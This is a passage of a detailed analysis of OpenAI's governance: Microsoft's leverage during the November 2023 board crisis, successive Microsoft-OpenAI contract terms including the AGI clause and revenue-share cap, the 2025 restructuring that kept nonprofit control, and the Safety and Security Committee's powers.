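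Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made that argument much harder to apply. With the licence and OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have carried on much of the work without OpenAI's mission or board, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in. This was probably Microsoft's most important contribution, because it affected people who had no financial stake.

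A merger with Anthropic might have given the directors another option, by placing the staff under leaders with similar concerns about safety. But Microsoft's consent rights covered mergers, so it could probably have blocked the deal. It is unclear whether the "practical obstacles" included this right.

Microsoft could also have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, since OpenAI could not have moved to another cloud in a few days. GeekWire's account of the documents mentions no such threat. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to file a message containing one if they had found it, though an executive could have made the threat by telephone. Microsoft also had a strong reason not to cut OpenAI off, because its own customers used OpenAI's models and Nadella was trying to assure them that service would continue. The directors must have known how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft, even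 if nobody mentioned it.

The board weakened its position by explaining so little. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Murati texted Altman during the crisis, "Sam this is very bad." In her testimony, she criticised his management but said she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

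It is unclear whether a better explanation would have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, yet both signed the letter to bring him back, which suggests that the evidence alone would not have won over the staff. But they signed on Monday, when OpenAI was already falling apart. If the directors had won senior staff's support beforehand and set out their evidence on Friday, the company might never have reached that point. Telling Microsoft earlier would have been risky, since Nadella could have used the time to warn Altman or organise opposition.

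### Microsoft's say over the new directors

While Altman negotiated his return on 21 November, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. GeekWire published the names after the court released them in 2026. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, and later testified that both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Neither joined OpenAI's board.

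Microsoft got only some of what it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky a proposition." Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation suggested by Nadella, became a director in March 2024, but most of the other people Microsoft's executives recommended never joined the board.

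Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that legal right, but Altman was negotiating with it and evidently wanted to propose candidates Microsoft would accept. GeekWire described the result as close to a "shadow veto," which seems fair for the candidates linked to rivals but too strong for Summers.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested as directors had a background in safety. He said he did not think safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up." Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. A partner with billions at stake will naturally want directors who can keep a company stable, but may care much less whether they are willing to stop a release.

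### The observer seat

In a message to staff on 29 November, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives, saying they "had our backs" and had been ready to take in everyone if he could not return. He and Taylor announced in the same message that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft had pushed for the position after the dismissal, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). An observer would have made it harder for the board to surprise Microsoft again, though directors could still have talked privately, as the four had done in 2023.

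Microsoft had also avoided spending $25 billion on a new lab. The day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Nadella testified that hiring Altman's team had never been his preferred outcome and that he had mainly wanted to keep them from going to competitors.

The UK competition authority, the CMA, opened an inquiry on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. It eventually found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not fully control it, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

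Microsoft gave up its observer seat on 9 July 2024, a little over seven months after OpenAI announced the position. It said that OpenAI's governance had improved enough to make the seat unnecessary. Bass (2024) linked the decision to growing regulatory scrutiny of large technology firms' influence over AI. Apple dropped its plan to take a similar role at the same time, and OpenAI said it would have no observers. The regulatory explanation is more convincing than Microsoft's, because better governance is a weak reason to stop observing the board of a company in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion.

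### What legal control was worth

The old directors were able to bargain because nobody else had the legal power to replace them. The employees had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and Altman had to return without a board seat and accept an independent review. Most of these concessions did not last long. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," and he rejoined the board.

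The directors had the right to choose a chief executive but could not make anyone work for the one they chose. A board in that position needs the support of enough senior staff to keep the company running, and ideally a second source of computing in case its main supplier takes the other side, but OpenAI's board had neither in 2023.

It is still unclear how much Microsoft could have achieved alone, because OpenAI's staff also wanted Altman back. If Microsoft had stayed neutral, employees could have followed him to a new company funded by investors. They would have had to find chips and rebuild their models without a licence, which might have given the directors weeks to win some of them back. If the staff had supported the board, Microsoft's offer to hire them would have been useless. Microsoft would then have had to threaten to withhold money or computing from OpenAI, at the risk of disrupting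 its own products.

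## The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI first announced their agreement in July 2019 and have amended it several times since. The licence that weakened OpenAI's directors in November 2023 was part of this agreement. At first OpenAI had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. Since April 2026 it has been free to sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's sales through 2030.

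Neither company has published the full contract, but they have announced the main terms of each version. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI posted matching lists of changes, and in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft posted matching lists of further changes. The 20% revenue share and the early test for AGI come from press reports. In the table, Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and the API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

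| Date | Money | Exclusivity | Right of first refusal | Technology licence | Revenue share | AGI clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Microsoft is the only cloud supplier | None | Microsoft is the preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology | Not announced | AGI falls outside the licence |
| January 2023 | About $10 billion more from Microsoft | Microsoft remains the only cloud supplier | None | Pre-AGI technology | OpenAI pays a share, reportedly 20% | Profit test reportedly added |
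| January 2025 | New Azure order from OpenAI, size undisclosed | API only on Azure; other suppliers allowed for new capacity | Microsoft has first chance to supply new capacity | Continues through 2030 | Continues, with payments in both directions | Stays in place |
| October 2025 | OpenAI orders $250 billion more of Azure services | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Ended | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Lasts until a panel verifies AGI; OpenAI pays over a longer period | Expert panel must verify AGI |
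| April 2026 | No new order announced | Ended, but products ship first on Azure | None | Models and products through 2032, non-exclusive | OpenAI pays through 2030 under a total cap; Microsoft stops paying | Removed |

### How exclusivity wore away

Exclusivity was easier for OpenAI to accept when it was small and needed one supplier willing to build unusual machines. By 2025 OpenAI needed far more computing, and Microsoft had already said it was short of AI capacity. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new capacity instead of full exclusivity. Such a right can deter rival cloud companies even when Microsoft doesn't use it, because they have little reason to spend months preparing an offer if Microsoft can take the order at the end.

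OpenAI found other suppliers anyway. Fortune (2025) reported in September that it had signed a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Oracle, and that Microsoft now counted OpenAI as a competitor. The next month Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future cloud orders, and in return OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now negotiate with any supplier, though it had already promised much of its future spending to Microsoft.

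The October agreement kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure, including any API products that OpenAI developed with third parties. OpenAI could put its other products on any cloud. This distinction caused trouble in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let Amazon distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft said publicly that such collaborations "were always contemplated under our agreements," according to Financial Express. But *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, reported that Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal as a possible breach of contract. Microsoft did not sue, and two months after the Amazon deal it gave up Azure's exclusivity.

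### How the AGI clause worked

The 2019 agreement licensed only "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, because OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity would be hard to carry out if one large investor owned AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its board the power to decide when a system met that definition. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models, but any system the board judged to be AGI would fall outside its licence and other commercial terms.

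This protection was strong in principle, because the directors could keep AGI from Microsoft without buying back its investment or asking its permission. But they would have had to defend a vague definition against a partner with billions at stake. People can disagree for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work," and a system may do a job well in tests but badly in an office. OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

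The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Wired later reported that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met this test, but could not unreasonably withhold its agreement. It is unclear how the test fitted with the power of OpenAI's board to declare AGI.

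A profit test is easier to check than a comparison with human work, but it is a poor measure of what the nonprofit was worried about. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it. A much less capable system could pass the test if enough people subscribed. Requiring Microsoft's agreement also gave an investor some say over the limit meant to restrain it.

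In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. This requirement protected Microsoft by making a self-serving declaration much harder, and it moved the final decision away from OpenAI's board. The announcements did not name the panel's members.

The same agreement reduced what Microsoft would lose if AGI was verified. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, though not OpenAI's consumer hardware, Fortune (2025) reported. Verified AGI would still end the revenue share, the exclusive rights and Microsoft's access to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. That access would end in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft kept its rights to a model's architecture, the code for running and adjusting it, and its weights (the numbers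 a model learns in training), because research IP did not include them. A company can run a model with the weights and code, but it may need the research methods to build a better one.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The October terms set thresholds on how much computing it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. The thresholds were significantly above the computing then used to train leading models, so Microsoft had plenty of room to work below them.

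The April 2026 agreement removed the clause. OpenAI now owes its revenue share "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and Microsoft's licence runs to a fixed date. The Irish Times reported that the old clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. That report better describes the clause as it stood before October 2025, because Microsoft had since secured the models.

### From safeguard to bargaining tool

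OpenAI could benefit from the AGI clause without ever declaring AGI. For example, if Microsoft expected to receive $40 billion in future payments and saw a 15% chance that a declaration would stop them all, it should be willing to give up as much as $6 billion to remove the clause. If OpenAI privately put the chance at 5%, the clause would save it only $2 billion on average, so both companies would gain from any price between $2 billion and $6 billion. OpenAI could also raise the price by making Microsoft think a declaration was more likely, whether or not AGI was close.

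Microsoft worried that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company now had its revenue share "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause." The same person said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft had bargaining power in 2025 because OpenAI's restructuring needed its consent, and the clause helped OpenAI balance that power in the negotiations.

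The threat would still have been awkward to carry out. A disputed declaration could have put OpenAI in court for years against the company that supplied much of its computing. It would also have alarmed investors, who might have wondered which other contracts OpenAI would reinterpret. OpenAI therefore probably had more to gain from trading the clause away than from invoking it.

OpenAI got a valuable concession on research in the April settlement. It told the Financial Times that it had "established a wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP," except what Microsoft needs to sell products. Microsoft could still run OpenAI's models after another crisis like the one in November 2023, but as its knowledge of the latest methods goes out of date, it will depend more on persuading OpenAI's researchers to join it.

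The wind-down may also leave OpenAI's directors with one way to keep a dangerous system from Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies defined research IP to include models meant only for internal use or research. If that definition still applies, the directors could keep such a system inside OpenAI, and Microsoft would have no claim to it. But OpenAI could not then sell the system to anyone else, a much greater sacrifice than the original clause required.

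Both companies benefited from removing the AGI clause, and the public it was supposed to protect was represented in the negotiations only through the nonprofit. The 2032 date is far clearer than any test for AGI, and a court could easily enforce it. However, it gives no protection if AGI arrives before then, when the original clause would have mattered most.

### What changed hands in April 2026

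OpenAI's main gain was the freedom to sell everything through any cloud company, including Amazon and Google. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with both, so the new terms seemed to approve what was already happening. This was still useful, because a customer is more likely to sign a long contract if there is no risk that Microsoft will sue to stop it.

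Microsoft kept some priority, since OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities." Read literally, this wording releases OpenAI only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support a product. Microsoft might therefore be able to delay a launch on Amazon if it lacks the right chips but promises to install them. The companies have not said how long OpenAI would have to wait.

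Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, so OpenAI can now license the same models to Microsoft's rivals. Both companies announced that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Neither promised one after that, although The Irish Times reported that Microsoft would keep it.

In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on its own servers. Before the change, if a customer spent $100 on the models through Azure, Microsoft kept $80 and paid OpenAI $20, not counting computing costs. Now Microsoft keeps the whole $100, and the person familiar with its position called its access "royalty-free." If the customer buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI still keeps $80 and pays Microsoft $20.

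This makes Microsoft and OpenAI compete harder than before. OpenAI used to earn something when a customer chose Azure, but now it apparently earns nothing from that sale, so it has more reason to win the customer. Microsoft would also rather make the sale itself, though it still gets 20% if OpenAI makes it. The share also covers what OpenAI earns through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft said in February 2026 that it always had.

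Foley's colleagues disagreed about which company did better. Wes Miller thought the deal would help distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking customers in, and saw it as an admission that neither company was clearly ahead any more. David Berry thought Microsoft could now pick the best models from any lab, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud companies. Berry's point is persuasive for Microsoft's products, which already include models from Anthropic and others. But OpenAI also sells through ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people who don't care whose cloud it runs on.

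### What 20% of OpenAI's sales comes to

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Microsoft Dependence as a Business Risk in Investor Document*. At the reported rate of 20%, it would have owed Microsoft about $2.6 billion for that year. Neither company has confirmed the rate.

Microsoft's total revenue from OpenAI was much larger. It recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), which cites Microsoft's annual filing. The $2.6 billion is not an exact part of this total, because the two periods overlap by only six months. But OpenAI would have needed more than $120 billion in sales in twelve months for the revenue share alone to reach $24.1 billion, so most of the money must have come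 from renting computers to OpenAI.

Microsoft's receipts from OpenAI then rose to about $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, from an average of about $6 billion a quarter over the previous year, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft again gave no breakdown. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, as *Microsoft-Aktie* reported. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, and 20% of it would be $2.5 billion, or 25% of what Microsoft received in the September quarter. This estimate is rough because the revenue figure comes from a later date.

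The revenue share may account for much more of Microsoft's profit than of its revenue, because it costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, whereas cloud services require chips, buildings and electricity. If $7.5 billion of the quarter's total came from cloud services and Microsoft made a 20% profit on them, that profit would be $1.5 billion, less than the $2.5 billion from the revenue share. Microsoft doesn't publish its margin on OpenAI's business, as Prior stresses, so the real comparison could be quite different.

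Microsoft has also spent heavily to earn this money. By September 2026 it had paid OpenAI $12 billion of the $13 billion it had committed. The $12 billion is half of the revenue Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the year to June, and it excludes spending on data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI* reports a Microsoft estimate from May 2026 of more than €90 billion (about $100 billion) for its investment and the cost of hosting OpenAI's services. The article assigns this sum to a single financial year, but it more likely covers the whole partnership, since Microsoft's capital spending on all its businesses was about $41 billion in the last quarter of that year.

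### The cap

The companies announced a total cap on OpenAI's payments but not its size. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that The Information, citing one person, put the cap at $38 billion, and that Reuters could not immediately verify this. One person had earlier told the Financial Times that the cap was likely to be annual. The phrase "total cap" in the announcements fits The Information's account better.

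At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales, and would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. By that estimate, OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which implies sales of $675 billion in less than five years.

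The cap saves OpenAI far less if the company grows slowly. If its sales stay at $50 billion a year from May 2026 and the cap counts only payments from that date, OpenAI would reach the limit in early 2030. Without a cap it would owe about $47 billion by the end of that year, so the cap would save it about $9 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that the cap will take effect around 2028, which requires considerable growth, and concludes that without the cap OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure obligations peak.

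These figures help explain why Microsoft agreed. If it had been sure of receiving $135 billion, giving up $97 billion for certainty would have been a terrible trade, even with the end of its own payments. If it expected only $47 billion, it gave up much less. In that case, it would have come out ahead on the revenue share alone if it thought there was more than about a 19% chance that an AGI declaration would otherwise end all the payments. Its 24% stake in OpenAI also reduces the loss, because it indirectly owns about 24 cents of each dollar the cap saves.

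Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, Microsoft will have less interest in OpenAI's growth, because further sales will bring it nothing through the revenue share. Microsoft will still benefit from that growth as a shareholder and a seller of computing. Before the cap is reached, OpenAI has less reason to ask for a lower rate than it would under an unlimited share, because higher payments now mean it reaches the cap sooner.

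### How much Microsoft needs OpenAI

OpenAI warned potential investors in early 2026 that it relied on Microsoft for much of its money and computing. Microsoft's accounts show that it also depends heavily on OpenAI. Its commercial backlog, the value of customer orders not yet recorded as revenue, rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion at the end of December, after OpenAI placed its $250 billion order, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the new total, or about $281 billion.

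Investors disliked how much of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog came from OpenAI, and Microsoft's shares fell by double digits amid doubts about its AI spending. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reported that chief financial officer Amy Hood replied that the other 55% of the backlog came from a wide range of customers and had grown 28%. This was a fair answer about Microsoft's other business, but it did not reduce the risk in the OpenAI orders.

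Microsoft no longer gives OpenAI's share of its backlog directly, but its published growth rates allow an estimate. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678 billion, up 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* lists a backlog of $368 billion for June 2025. If none of that came from OpenAI, the backlog from other customers grew to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. Any OpenAI orders in the June 2025 backlog would raise this estimate. Subtracting the $250 billion order from December's $281 billion suggests that OpenAI had earlier orders of about $31 billion. If the June 2025 backlog included that amount, OpenAI's share in June 2026 was about $257 billion, or 38%.

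OpenAI also became a larger part of Microsoft's sales. The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's $331 billion revenue in the year to June 2026. The $10 billion in the next quarter was nearly 11% of that quarter's $92.3 billion. Bishop (2026) noted in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. In its accounts for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft had still reported that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue.

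This dependence probably strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position in April, but it wasn't the only factor. Microsoft had good reasons to settle even if it thought it would win a lawsuit over the Amazon deal. A lawsuit would have pitted it against the customer behind nearly half its backlog and reduced the value of its own shares in OpenAI. It would also have been embarrassing, because Elon Musk's case against both companies went to trial on the day they announced the new terms.

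OpenAI's leverage had limits. It had already ordered the computing, and the announcements do not suggest that it could simply cancel the order. Microsoft could have used any capacity that OpenAI refused, because it was still so short of chips that it gave its own products and research teams priority over Azure customers. OpenAI could not easily have found another supplier for $250 billion of computing.

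The balance could shift if OpenAI runs short of money. The Wall Street Journal reported that in late November 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. Some of that is ordinary billing delay, because a customer that buys $10 billion of services in a quarter will always have unpaid invoices. If OpenAI asked to take its computing later or pay less for it, Microsoft would have to choose between insisting on the contract and protecting its largest AI customer. Microsoft would find it harder to refuse than a partner with less money tied up in OpenAI.

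### Since April 2026

The companies do not appear to have amended the agreement again. On 30 November, *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), on the German investors' site AktienCheck, still described the April terms as current. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September. Microsoft did not explain the decline.

Meanwhile, Microsoft has been preparing to rely less on OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) linked Microsoft's new models to the rewritten contract, though the company had been free to pursue AGI by itself since October 2025. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that in Microsoft's new system "every model is substitutable." He claimed that one of Microsoft's own models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Matching a leading model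 on routine spreadsheet work is much easier than replacing it, and Microsoft's products still offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for harder tasks.

Microsoft can switch the model behind Excel in an update, but the revenue from OpenAI is harder to replace because Microsoft would need many new customers to take over the computing that OpenAI has ordered. Microsoft's backlog was almost unchanged at $677 billion in September, with about 30% due within twelve months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

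## OpenAI's restructuring and the bargaining over nonprofit control

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent in 2025 to replace its investors' unusual shares with ordinary ones. Its first plan, from December 2024, would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit could still appoint the company's directors, but it had exchanged its claim on OpenAI's largest possible profits for a 26% stake and a right to more shares later.

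### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company beneath it in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the company could earn no more than a set multiple of what they put in. OpenAI capped returns for its first investors at 100 times their money and said it expected lower caps for later ones. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, however profitable the company became.

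Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and the company's founding documents put public benefit ahead of profit, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, which reposts a WIRED article.

A profit cap is awkward for venture capital funds because they expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth grows fiftyfold, so the fund turns $1 billion into $5 billion. If the tenth had capped returns at ten times the investment, the fund would have got back $1 billion and made no profit.

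Investors could not vote to remove the directors during the crisis of November 2023, which gave them another reason to want OpenAI's structure changed. Ann Lipton, a business law professor at Tulane University, told Bloomberg Law that other businesses would probably avoid combining a nonprofit and a for-profit as OpenAI had. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen link OpenAI's tandem structure to friction on the board, the attempt to remove Altman and the departure of safety researchers.

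Investors disliked the features that OpenAI had presented to the public as safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." The group, which includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy organisations, became one of the restructuring's most persistent critics.

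### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would hire its own leaders and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. It would own shares in the corporation but have no more power than any other minority shareholder.

Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on whether one used its last valuation or the higher one it was then seeking. The nonprofit would have been rich for a charity. But if the corporation ignored its mission, only shareholders could have sued, and the state officials who supervise charities would have lost most of their power over OpenAI's business.

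### What investors could withhold

The investors had no vote on the restructuring plan, but they had attached conditions to their money. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, the investors reportedly gained the right to turn their shares into debt if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a round of up to $40 billion, which could reportedly shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

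SoftBank's condition was probably more powerful than the 2024 investors' right to take debt instead of shares. By October 2025 OpenAI's valuation had reached about $500 billion, more than three times what it was a year earlier, so an investor who took debt would have given up a large gain. The right mainly protected investors against a collapse. SoftBank could withhold $20 billion, about one and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

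Microsoft could block the restructuring through its consent right. It also held capped interests and stood to gain from ordinary shares, but it had less reason to hurry because the deadlines on other investors' money put pressure on OpenAI rather than Microsoft. Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27% and the longer technology licence described in the previous section.

These investors mainly needed uncapped shares that they could eventually sell on a stock exchange. None of them needed the nonprofit to lose control, because OpenAI could issue those shares and still leave the nonprofit in charge of appointing directors, as it later did.

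### How the nonprofit kept control

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the clearest power to stop the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in her state, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state.

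Either attorney general could have sued. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won could have lasted beyond the investors' December 2025 deadline and cost it SoftBank's $20 billion. The deadline was supposed to pressure OpenAI to restructure, but it also gave the attorneys general more leverage over the terms.

Campaigners urged state attorneys general to intervene. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, not to build it, and that ending nonprofit control would breach the directors' special duty to the public. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's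 charitable focus.

Elon Musk opposed the plan in court and also tried to buy control of OpenAI. In February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer. It was more than three times the $30 billion stake that the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Musk was bidding for control and the $30 billion would have paid the nonprofit for giving it up. But that made the comparison worse for OpenAI, since sellers normally charge extra for control.

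Musk's bid also gave OpenAI's managers a reason of their own to keep the nonprofit in charge. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain points out that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, such rights chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders.

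OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. This is probably the main explanation, because closing the deal over the objections of two attorneys general would have been much riskier for OpenAI than ignoring an open letter.

Bargaining continued for nearly six months after the May announcement. In its reply to the announcement, Not For Private Gain objected that a public benefit corporation's directors would not have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation required it. In late October, Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for 20 commitments. The deal met Not For Private Gain's objection only for safety and security. The table compares the results with the earlier structures, using Not For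 Private Gain's analysis.

| | Structure of 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit board governs it | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's powers | Foundation appoints all directors |
| Directors' duty | Mission comes first | Mission balanced with other interests | Mission only on safety and security; balance elsewhere |
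| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% and a warrant |
| Special power over AGI | Nonprofit governs it | None | None beyond its powers over safety and directors |

California also had a reason to accept a compromise, because it stood to lose if OpenAI left. The first commitment in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the corporation in the state, and the introduction credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the economy.

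### Who appoints and removes the directors

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds special Class N shares in the new corporation, OpenAI Group. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no voting power.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the certificate of incorporation, this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. With the seven directors of October 2025, the limit was two a year. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own candidates. They could still remove a director who they thought cared too much about the mission, and this may make directors more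 careful about opposing them.

If every ordinary share counts in such a vote, the Foundation's original 26% was not enough to block a director's removal alone, and it would have needed allies with a little over 7%. Microsoft and the Foundation together held 53%, so the other shareholders could not reach two-thirds unless one of the two joined them. Microsoft could therefore protect any director the Foundation wanted to keep, or help other investors remove that director. Microsoft had no vote when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

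The Class N shares also give the Foundation consent rights. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or its major assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, or change its charter in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote in director elections, except for some that it issues in acquisitions.

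The Foundation can waive these protections, which is their main weakness. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, its powers last as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general time to go to court before the Foundation agrees to the change.

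A stock-market listing could put these rights under pressure. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft listing papers, though Altman has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. If new investors wanted a say in choosing directors, OpenAI would have to ask the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the board of the company that needs the money.

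### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Foundation has its most direct power over OpenAI's products through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The corporation also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

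The corporation's directors have a matching duty. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." This is much stricter than the ordinary duty in a public benefit corporation. If the directors delay a dangerous model and the company loses $5 billion in sales, a shareholder would have little basis to complain that they neglected profits, because the certificate forbids them to consider profits in that decision.

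For everything else, the directors can balance shareholders' interests against the mission as usual. The definition of safety therefore matters, but the agreements do not define it clearly. It presumably covers a decision to shorten a model's safety tests, but it might not cover lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes the lack of an explicit extension of the strict duty to lobbying. A September 2024 document describes the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI has not published it or the contract.

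The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the September 2026 update from Not For Private Gain (2026). It had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose, but two delays of unknown length do not show what would happen if it tried to cancel an important product.

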